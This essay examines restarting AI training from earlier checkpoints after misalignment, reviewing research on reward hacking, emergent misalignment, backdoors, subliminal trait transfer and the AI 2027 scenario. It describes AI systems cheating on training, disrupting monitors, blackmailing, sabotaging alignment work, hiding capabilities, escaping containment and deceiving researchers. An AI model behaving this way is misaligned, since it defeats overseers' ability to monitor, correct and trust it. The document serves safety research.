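The most obvious alternative training path is to close the loopholes. Golechha and colleagues did this in control runs that used the same reinforcement learning with the cheats disabled. The larger Olmo model was significantly less misaligned in the control than after learning to cheat. The smaller one became slightly more misaligned even in the control, so it is less clear how much of its bad behaviour came from learning to cheat.

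Developers can close only the loopholes they know about. Golechha and colleagues built their loopholes on purpose and could switch them off. OpenAI learned how its models had been exploiting their training tasks only when it reviewed its records after the Hugging Face break-in.

MacDiarmid and colleagues tried an alternative, inoculation prompting, in which they told the model in its training prompt that cheating was allowed. The model still cheats, but according to Dubiński and colleagues, the method substantially reduced the wider misalignment, and Anthropic has used it to train its production models.

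The usual explanation is that permission changes what cheating implies about the assistant. For example, an observer might be 99 per cent sure that an assistant is honest, and believe that when cheating is forbidden, an honest assistant cheats 1 per cent of the time and a dishonest one 80 per cent. After seeing the assistant cheat once, the observer should put the chance that it is dishonest at about 45 per cent. If cheating is allowed, an honest assistant might also cheat 80 per cent of the time, and the observer's estimate would stay at 1 per cent. Training strengthens whatever in the model already tends to produce the rewarded behaviour, although it doesn't calculate probabilities like these. That may be a general tendency towards dishonesty when cheating is forbidden, but when cheating is allowed, a tendency to follow instructions is enough to produce it.

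The results outside Anthropic are weaker. Golechha and colleagues trained the smaller Olmo model with six different prompts, some permitting or requesting the cheats and others forbidding them. The model learned to cheat with all six, soonest when asked to. Permission didn't clearly reduce the wider misalignment, and runs with these added prompts had the highest rates of disrupting the monitor and framing the colleague.

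Dubiński and colleagues found that permission can also leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the same questions came with a note about preparing materials for a class.

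In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. They then used the same prompt with unrelated questions. The model gave misaligned answers 21.6 per cent of the time if another model had written the training examples, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. The lower figure is probably the better guide to Anthropic's method, because reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own attempts, although these experiments used supervised training on examples instead.

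Even when permission works perfectly, the resulting model still cheats. That may be acceptable in a chatbot that rarely writes code, but developers who want an AI researcher need to be able to trust its results.

### Repairing the model afterwards

Developers could also keep the model that cheated and give it ordinary safety training, which costs much less than going back to an earlier checkpoint. MacDiarmid and colleagues tried this, and Dubiński and colleagues report that the model stayed misaligned in some contexts.

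Their own experiments show that a model can pass standard tests after safety training and still give misaligned answers to other prompts. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. On the standard questions, misaligned answers fell almost to zero. But when the prompt told the model to format its answer as Python code, as in the insecure-code training, 0.41 per cent of answers (about one in 250) were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The safety training had removed most of the problem, but a coding agent would regularly receive prompts of this kind.

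Mixing good and bad examples in a single round of training hid the problem more thoroughly. When insecure code made up 90 per cent of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions, but to 25 per cent when the prompt resembled the code. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. One of these models answered normally when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A developer who didn't know about the recipes would have had little reason to test prompts about fishing.

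Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiments showed in 2024 that safety training could fail to remove hidden bad behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

Some repairs work well by the available measures. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers took a model that had become misaligned through training on faulty code and realigned it with further training on correct data. The internal features most responsible for the misalignment also became less active, which is better evidence that the repair worked than good answers alone.

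AI can now design some of these repairs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to fix, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten, and worked on a test the agents hadn't trained against and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

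All ten problems already had public tests, so the agents could measure their progress. Repair may well be the sensible choice when someone has identified a failure and can measure it. Restarting is more useful when developers suspect there are problems the tests don't detect, because a checkpoint from before the bad training can't contain habits the model learned from it.

### Going back part of the way

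A checkpoint from the middle of the bad training might keep most of what the model learned and avoid most of the harm. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for such checkpoints while training 12 public models on insecure code. They also trained a copy of each model on secure code. For each model that became misaligned, they found the last checkpoint at which it was not significantly more misaligned than the copy trained on secure code.

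Misalignment appeared in seven runs, usually after the model had learned nearly all of the skill that the training was meant to teach. The last safe checkpoint had at least 90 per cent of that skill in five of the runs, and 87 and 75 per cent in the other two. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the skill by step 8 of 40 in one run and all of it by step 8 in another, and neither had shown signs of wider harm by then.

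The safe point ranged from step 8 in some runs to step 36 in another. For one model, Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 in the first run and step 12 in the second. Developers therefore couldn't decide in advance when to stop, so they would have to save checkpoints often and test each one.

The method failed when the skill was close to the harm. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 models to give reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned, on average after learning only 39 per cent of the task. They could not keep 90 per cent of the skill in any of the models and avoid the misalignment. Redevelopment depends a great deal on whether AI research is more like insecure code or reckless medical advice in this respect. The July attack on Hugging Face, which the agents' persistence and cooperation made worse, suggests that research skill and harm may be hard to separate.

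Larger models were more vulnerable to misalignment. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both runs on insecure code, and each had more than 200 billion weights. The correlation between model size and the severity of misalignment was 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medicine. If the trend continues, experiments on small models will make restarting look easier than it would be for a company's largest model.

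A checkpoint that passed the tests could still misbehave. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained, misaligned model, while the early checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as the copy trained on secure code.

Schreiber and Goldstein chose earlier checkpoints but didn't train new models from them. A full test of redevelopment would involve loading the checkpoint from step 8, teaching the rest of the skill in some other way, and checking whether the misalignment came back. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) gives a reason to run that test for a long time. Its method restrains the internal features linked to misalignment while a model trains. This worked for one pass through the training data, but when training continued, the misalignment eventually returned with the restraint still in place.

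### Whether good early training lasts

Developers who restart from an early enough checkpoint can also add something to the model's training before they continue. Pachocki worries that a model with good values early on could lose them under hard training later. Anthropic tested a mild version of this in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026).

Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general training in conversation and tool use. The other three were also trained on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Two of those three then got extra examples of good conduct or of Claude explaining its values. All four went through the same reinforcement learning. The versions that behaved better at the start still behaved better at the end, and all four improved during this training.

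The reinforcement learning in this experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was the kind least likely to undo the earlier training. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. Their experiment shows that the effects of good early training can last through mild further training like this, but Pachocki is concerned about intensive training on difficult goals.

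Anthropic also compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to use unethical means to reach a goal. In tests where the model could succeed by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime, it did so 22 per cent of the time before this training. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to do such things in very similar situations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

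The most efficient training data was a set of conversations, very unlike the tests, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. It worked as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times as large, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit. In a separate comparison, training on documents about the constitution combined with stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

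Training on cases like the test can also make the test useless. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on such cases and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. Developers who restart because a model failed a test would be tempted to train the next model until it passes. They would learn more by keeping that test out of the new training.

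OpenAI got less encouraging results with a similar approach. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, its researchers trained a model on documents about badly behaved AI before its reasoning training. The documents made the model behave worse in closely related situations, but this effect tended to disappear after the reasoning training. Documents about well-behaved AI made no substantial difference in realistic conversations and agent tasks. This suggests that documents about badly behaved AI in an early checkpoint's training data may do little lasting harm, but also that developers may not be able to protect a new model by adding documents about well-behaved AI.

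The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so each result could be right for its own case. Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, also cautions in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### When nobody knows the cause

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what had gone wrong because they had arranged it. They could remove the cheats, the insecure code or the bad medical advice and compare the results. After a real incident, developers may not know what to remove. When Anthropic investigated the 2026 cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it could not identify a single root cause. It hypothesizes that changes to its reinforcement learning and alignment training have since reduced the biased reasoning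 involved.

Its audits before release had also given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. A company in that position could restart from an early checkpoint and repeat the mistake, because its training plan might still include the faulty part. It could train models from the same checkpoint under different plans and compare them, but it would be judging them with the kind of test that had just missed the problem.

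Lindsey's team is looking inside the models for causes, partly because the models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that went through bad training may be the best evidence about that training, so developers have a reason to keep it for study, as long as none of its output reaches the restarted model.

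## Subliminal learning: how a later model's traits could enter a restarted one

Developers who go back to an early checkpoint still have the later, more capable model, and its help could save them months. It could write training data, grade the new model's answers, supply code and describe what it had learned about training. But some of this help might bring back the traits that the developers restarted to avoid. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., July 2025) showed that one model can acquire another's traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits.

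### A preference for owls, passed on through numbers

The basic experiment uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the procedure, which they repeated:

1. The researchers give the teacher a trait, for example by telling it that it loves owls.
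2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. The researchers train the student on the remaining lists.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal, without mentioning owls.

When the teacher and student were both copies of GPT-4.1, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, named the same animal or tree 12 per cent of the time. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

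Harmful traits also passed through lists of numbers. A student trained on lists from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that one student, asked what it would do as ruler of the world, proposed eliminating humanity.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much misalignment a student model inherits from its teacher. The researchers trained a small Llama model to give harmful answers about medicine or sport, then used it to teach a normal copy of the same model. The lessons covered either a broad set of harmless questions or mathematics problems. When the teacher wrote the answers to the harmless questions, another AI model filtered out any that were harmful. The teacher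 gave misaligned answers 83.3 per cent of the time. The student did so 6.7 per cent of the time before the lessons, and the table shows its rate afterwards.

| What the teacher supplied | Harmless questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Written answers, with the probability of every possible next word | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Only a score for each word of the student's own answers | 67.2% | 24.5% |

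Transfer mostly fails when the teacher and student come from different base models. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a Qwen model to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. Training a Qwen student on such answers raised its counting score from 27.3 to as much as 59.8 per cent. An Nvidia model trained the same way scored 9.5 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for its control, although the Nvidia model could learn to count when trained on the task directly. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits did pass between different models when the questions covered a broad range of subjects.

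### Why a shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student model starts with the same weights as its teacher, a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the training data are about.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, put the central step in a simple form. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights since the shared start, and let J describe how the outputs used in training respond to a small change in each weight. The student's first step, s, is proportional to JᵀJΔ, so

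s · Δ ∝ ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The left side is positive when the student moves in the teacher's direction. The right side is a square, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on those outputs.

Suppose a teacher and a student start as identical networks with two weights, a and b, both set to 0, and the student trains only to match the teacher's output, a + b. If the teacher acquires a trait by moving to a = 2 and b = 0, its output becomes 2. The student raises both weights to match that output, and it acquires some of the trait because a has increased. If the trait had instead moved the teacher to a = 1 and b = −1, the teacher's output would still be 0, and the student would learn nothing because its own output is already 0.

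The theorem covers only a small first step of training, and real training takes many steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed the whole of training in a small network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three meaningless ones. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student, which had the same starting weights, learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55 per cent of digits on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

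The student's steps were almost unrelated to learning digits, but about 78 per cent of them moved it very slightly towards learning them. When Kitkana and Arora removed the small part of each step that did this, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, but the student still matched the meaningless outputs as well as before.

Language models seem to work in a similar way. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction to love an animal adds a roughly constant pattern to the teacher's internal activity. Training on the teacher's numbers adds nearly the same pattern to the student's. Different models represent the same animal with different patterns, which would explain why one model's numbers rarely affect a different model.

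### How robust the effect is

van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect in a Qwen model, found it weaker in Google's Gemma, and found almost none in the French model Ministral. Preferences for politicians passed on more strongly than preferences for animals. The Qwen control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of its answers, and the student of a teacher that favoured Trump did so in about 78 per cent. But students became less likely to name some animals, such as elephants, after training on numbers from a teacher that loved them.

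The most serious doubt is whether the effect depends on the training method. Most experiments on public models use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect was strongest with medium-sized additions and disappeared when training could change all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found that preferences did not transfer in three models when all the weights were trained. A company that redeveloped a model from an early checkpoint would probably train all of its weights.

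That doesn't rule the effect out. The digit network acquired its skill through full training, though it was tiny. Askin and colleagues also point to Anthropic's reward-hacking experiments, where a model trained only on the episodes without cheating was still misaligned. They count this as subliminal learning in a realistic training process.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the prompt. They trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, using a prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student named wolves up to 98 per cent of the time with that prompt, but about 1 per cent of the time with Qwen's usual prompt. This makes the trait less likely to appear in ordinary use, but also easier for testers to miss.

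### Why a restart resembles these experiments

None of these studies restarted a model with help from the one it was replacing, so applying their results to redevelopment is an inference. In the example of the company that went back to its month 4 checkpoint after developing a dangerous agent by month 10, the month 10 model is the teacher and the restarted model is the student. Both start from the month 4 weights. Developers return to that checkpoint to keep the early training, but sharing those weights could also make the new model receptive to the old one's traits.

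Cloud and colleagues warned, in a passage quoted by Live Science, that data from a misaligned model "might transfer misalignment to later versions of the model". In a restart, the data would go to a model that developers had chosen because it predated the misalignment.

The resemblance is imperfect, because six months of intensive training changes a model far more than an instruction to love owls. In Zhang and Chen's small networks, transfer grew stronger as the teacher first moved away from the shared start, then weakened as it moved further. An older checkpoint might therefore be safer in this respect too. But some of the signal can survive separate training. Blank and colleagues compared two versions of an Olmo model, one trained for conversation and the other for long reasoning. Steering either version towards a trait made it better at predicting numbers the other had written under the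 influence of that trait. The researchers didn't test whether either version would acquire the trait from the other's numbers.

The traits that developers worry about are also more complicated than a favourite animal. Dubiński and colleagues altered a teacher model's internal activity so that it cheated at chess, then trained students on 100,000 of its number lists. The students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model and at most 7.3 per cent for the controls.

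They also taught a model to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its numbers answered in French 23.5 per cent of the time when the prompt contained such a name, and never when it didn't. A restarted model could acquire a dangerous habit in the same way and pass every test that didn't include the trigger. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities, which carry more information than its finished text. A student trained only on finished text needed about 3.4 million examples before it first answered in French.

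### What developers might carry back

**Data** written by the later model is the closest match to the experiments. Reading the data is a poor way to check it for hidden traits. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the panda-loving model's numbers from ordinary ones, it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Developers could run a better check, based on the experiments' control, by training one copy of the checkpoint on the later model's answers and another on the checkpoint's own answers to the same questions, then comparing how the two behave. This would find only the differences they test for.

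Letting the later model choose among human-written texts may not be safe either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a method that produces subliminal learning by selecting existing examples that a biased teacher agrees with.

**Grades** can pass on a grader's traits even though the new model writes all the answers itself. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, scoring the student's own words passed on more misalignment than writing answers for it, at least on the harmless questions. Those scores covered every word, and a single pass or fail for a whole answer carries much less information. But *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists preference labels, which record which of two answers is better, among the known carriers of traits. Developers could use software tests as graders wherever possible. Elsewhere, people could regrade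 a random sample and look for a consistent bias, though finding a small one would take a large sample.

**Code** written by the later model is data like any other if the restarted model trains on it. If the code only runs the training process, the restarted model never learns to imitate it, so subliminal learning doesn't apply. The code could still contain an ordinary fault or a deliberate trick, which people can look for by reading it, running it in isolation and comparing its results with those of the old code. These checks would be easier for a short scheduling rule like AlphaEvolve's than for a hundred thousand lines.

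**Written findings** are probably the safest help the later model can give, if only people read them. Suppose it finds that training goes better with half the usual step size. An engineer can test this on a small model and then change one number, which leaves little room for a hidden signal. Drexler's suggestion that a system keep its results in a compact form, such as a theorem, would help for the same reason. The advice could still be bad, or could lead engineers to use methods that recreate the later model's habits, so the small test should measure behaviour as well as skill.

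Putting the reports themselves into the training data would remove this protection. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model with a strong preference for a particular animal to paraphrase ordinary text, then strictly filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning. Training a student model on the remaining paraphrases raised its preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference transferred even when the text expressed dislike of the animal.

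### The price of a different starting model

A new base model would avoid most of the known transfer, but the company would lose the pretraining that made the checkpoint worth keeping. In the earlier example, going back to month 4 left 12 months of work before the new path produced an AI able to improve AI. Starting from new random weights would make that 16 months, and the company would have to pay for a second pretraining run. It could avoid the extra delay by pretraining two base models at the start and keeping one in reserve, but it would still pay for both.

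It isn't clear how different the second model would have to be to prevent the transfer. In the digit network that Li and colleagues studied, the transfer depended on both models having the same random starting weights, so a second run of the same design with new random starting weights might be enough. The language model experiments compared models from different developers, which differed in design and training data as well as starting weights.

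Developers would give up less by changing the helper than by changing the student, because they could keep their checkpoint and get data and grades from another company's model, or from one of their own with a separate origin. They would lose some of the later model's skill, and they would still have to check the helper for visible faults, because any student can learn from openly bad examples.

### Countermeasures, and what nobody has tested

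Several methods try to block the signal while still using the teacher. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents STIFLE, which identified and prevented the transfer of traits without making the student worse at its task. Another method ignores the few words or numbers where the trait most affects the teacher's choice. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that five of these per answer carried about 70 per cent of the measured signal, but the researchers found them by comparing the teacher with and without a trait they already knew about.

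The method that worked in Kitkana and Arora's digit network also requires knowing the trait. They tried liminal training, which doesn't require this. It keeps the student close to its original behaviour early in training, then gradually relaxes this constraint. Liminal training had worked in small language models, but in the digit network it only reduced accuracy from 55 to 49 per cent.

Limiting how much of the later model's data the restarted model is trained on may help, since demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). A company that uses a few hundred examples may therefore face less risk than one that has the later model write a whole curriculum.

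An aligned teacher can also pass on good behaviour. Askin and colleagues made student models misaligned, then trained them with an aligned teacher, using data unrelated to safety. The students' behaviour returned almost to normal. A company might therefore use an early, harmless model to repair the later one, although the faults in these students were narrow and newly introduced.

Dubiński and colleagues say they haven't established how much any of this matters in commercial training, where the data are larger and more varied. It is also unknown whether a trait can pass between two large models after months of separate training, whether pass-or-fail grades alone can transmit it, and whether long-range goals would transfer as cheating at chess did. Researchers could begin with a public model that has early checkpoints available. They would train all its weights at length to give it a bad habit,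 then restart twice from the same early checkpoint, once with the later model's help and once without.

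## What going back costs: the AI 2027 scenario and OpenAI's 2026 training pause

A company that returns to an early checkpoint loses the time it spent on the model it abandons, while its competitors keep working. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed account of such a loss, is a fictional scenario in which an American company called OpenBrain discovers that its best researcher, an AI system, is working against it. A story can't show that a restart would succeed, but this one describes steps that arguments about restarting usually skip. In reality, OpenAI interrupted its training in July and August 2026. That interruption was much more limited than the one in the scenario, and the company published figures on what happened to its computing power.

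### How OpenBrain goes back

By September 2027 in the story, a model called Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. Its predecessor, Agent-3, helps monitor it and finds that copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment tasks when random noise is added to them, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to sabotage the work. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it often processes concepts related to deception and AI takeover when its tasks give it no reason to.

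Each sign could have an innocent explanation, since the probes also give false alarms. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent successor. The company's leaders hesitate because DeepCent, a fictional Chinese rival, is only two months behind.

In October, a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Under heavy public pressure, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down, but doesn't immediately shut down Agent-4. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, forcing them to write to one another in English. Researchers then load frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, isolate them, and ask each one the same questions about its past research.

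The isolated, frozen versions contradict one another. The researchers work out that Agent-4 had learned to interpret the inner workings of neural networks and had hidden this so that it could pass its own goals to the next model. OpenBrain now has enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down and restarts older models such as Agent-3. Questioning frozen versions about what the newest model is hiding is a use for checkpoints beyond the two Drexler describes.

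OpenBrain then builds a new model, Safer-1, from the pretraining of Agent-2, which is older than Agent-3. According to a note to the scenario, OpenBrain removes the wordless internal memory that the later models used for reasoning, so that people can read Safer-1's thoughts in English. It also adds software that paraphrases those thoughts, to make hidden codes harder to use.

Safer-1 is much less capable than Agent-4. It speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, while Agent-4 could speed it up by a factor of 70. In one month, Agent-4 could do almost six years of research at the unassisted pace, compared with less than two years for Safer-1.

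Going back doesn't fix the misalignment either. Safer-1 goes through largely the same training as Agent-4 and also acquires bad goals, but people can see those goals. OpenBrain has to train many more misaligned models, read their reasoning and change the training before it gets a model with the intended goals, Safer-2, in January 2028.

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that this ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions", and they don't recommend it as a plan. Two of its assumptions look weaker than they did in April 2025. OpenBrain trains Safer-1 with Agent-4's help, which looks riskier since the subliminal learning experiments. The repair also depends on reading the models' reasoning, a method Pachocki says is becoming less dependable.

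### What keeps OpenBrain in the race

Safer-2 is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October, so OpenBrain needs roughly three months to return to its old level. By December, DeepCent has caught up.

OpenBrain survives because the US government intervenes. The President uses emergency powers to shut down the most advanced AI projects at five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing rises from 20 to 50 per cent, while the Chinese company DeepCent has about 10 per cent. American cyberattacks, and DeepCent's precautions against them, slow DeepCent by about 25 per cent at first and 40 per cent later. By February, OpenBrain is slightly ahead again.

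No company could arrange this for itself, and the story gives OpenBrain more leeway than a real company might have. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a closer race, in which two American rivals start 2027 only one month behind. It also expresses doubt that a company would manage to shut down Agent-4 so easily.

### What OpenAI stopped in July and August 2026

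OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its research systems, and on 20 July it temporarily shut down a service it used to run code during training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and strengthened its research environments during the pause. Other research continued, some of it under tighter controls.

On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking ability, and moved work on the model into more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall.

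These percentages also reveal how much of the computing Astra had been using. Let A be its allocation before the new limits and B the allocation to all other models. Then

0.172B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592A

so B is about 2.9 times A. Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

The figures cover one week and only the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed. They don't show how far Astra's allocation fell from its normal level, because they start from an unusual period. Between 20 July and 6 August, most Astra-class computing went into testing safety and security improvements.

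Even so, they show how little a restriction on one model may slow a company. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that the safety restriction had this effect inside a company that wanted it to work. The result is more encouraging for a developer considering a restart, because researchers can use the chips freed by abandoning a model to redevelop it. But they can also use those chips on other models that may have the same fault.

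OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards also caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads had yet to move to the new environments. OpenAI's expanded monitoring used extra computing equal to about 20 per cent of the model use it monitored.

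### Why a pause is not a restart

When training resumes after a pause, it normally continues from the latest weights, so the model keeps any unwanted behavior it has learned. Developers can use the pause to improve later training, but pausing doesn't return them to a model from before the problem.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave misalignment as a reason for slowing down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him telling the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Mowshowitz concluded that either the problem went beyond the models exposed to the agents' message board, or OpenAI had not reverted its other models.

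OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra but still released it in early September. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated as a critical cybersecurity risk. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra showed about half as many signs of serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company credits changes throughout development, including the choice of pretraining data. It probably chose that data before the pause, since Astra was already in reinforcement learning by July.

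OpenAI had handled an earlier problem in a similar way. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that behaved in ways the company's tests had missed. Staff paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

### Real cases of discarding a model

The closest real case to redevelopment began on 20 September 2026, when another OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for about two and a half more hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI will not resume training that model and plans a fresh run with more alignment training.

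OpenAI decided to discard a run for safety reasons and try again. TechSpot doesn't say whether the new run will start from random weights or from a saved checkpoint. The new run would be a good test of redevelopment if OpenAI published how the old and new models behaved on the same evaluations. In July, the company had also stopped training the research model behind the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. A company can cancel a release without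 deleting the model or changing how it trains the next one.

Restoring an earlier version of a product is easier. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering and restored the previous version within days. The company lost very little because the old version was finished and its users already knew it.

### When the lead survives

Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival when it discovers that its newest model is dangerous and returns to a six-month-old checkpoint. The rival continues at its usual pace and learns nothing from the developer. The developer gets no further use from the abandoned model and succeeds on its first attempt at redevelopment.

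The developer already knows many of the methods it needs, so it may cover the lost ground faster the second time. Let c be the age of the checkpoint in months, g the rival's distance behind, and s the speed of redevelopment compared with the original speed. The developer returns to its old level after c/s months, and by then its lead is

g − c/s

If s is 2, for example, the developer needs three months to return to its old level, and the rival reaches that level at the same moment.

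| Speed of redevelopment | Months to return to the old level | Position at that point | Position if staff first spend a month investigating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 6 | Rival 3 months ahead | Rival 4 months ahead |
| Twice as fast | 3 | Level | Rival 1 month ahead |
| Three times as fast | 2 | Developer 1 month ahead | Level |

The developer keeps its lead only if s is greater than c/g, which is 2 here. Halving the checkpoint's age helps as much as doubling the speed of the work. If the developer had noticed the problem sooner and could use a checkpoint three months old, it would be level with its competitor even at the original speed, and at twice that speed it would keep a six-week lead.

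Developers could save time by reusing code and skipping experiments that failed, but they would still need chips for large training runs and new tests for the new path. If extra monitoring made the work take 20 per cent longer, the developer's lead at triple speed would shrink from a month to about 18 days. At double speed, the developer would be about 18 days behind its rival. If the first attempt failed and the developer had to repeat it, it would be a month behind even at triple speed.

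*AI 2027* implies a speed of about three, because OpenBrain takes about three months to redo roughly nine months of progress. Agent-2 had finished pretraining by January 2027. With a two-month lead for OpenBrain, the formula puts DeepCent one month ahead, but the cyberattacks and the extra computing power make up for that month. AI does nearly all of OpenBrain's research, so a company whose staff still did much of the work might not reach that speed.

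### Slowing down together

A rule that applied to both developers could remove the penalty. If the rival stopped for the whole of the redevelopment, the developer would return to its old level with its three-month lead intact, however long that took. Anthropic has called for ways to make such a slowdown possible, and expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped.

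Anthropic admits that checking a pause agreement would be harder than checking most weapons treaties. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and the chips have many ordinary uses. A company that secretly continued training could take the lead. The agreement would also have to state what starts a pause, what ends it, and who decides. Who decides would matter a great deal for restarts, since a company could falsely report a problem to hold its rivals back.

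Kokotajlo and colleagues think a promise by both sides to switch off their chips would be the easiest to check, because inspectors can see whether the machines are running. Some hidden chips might remain, and they estimate that a secret cluster with 5 per cent of a country's former computing power could do AI research at about 5 per cent of the former speed. Over a six-month restart, a rival with such a cluster would gain about nine days. Over many years, the side that was better at hiding chips would gain more.

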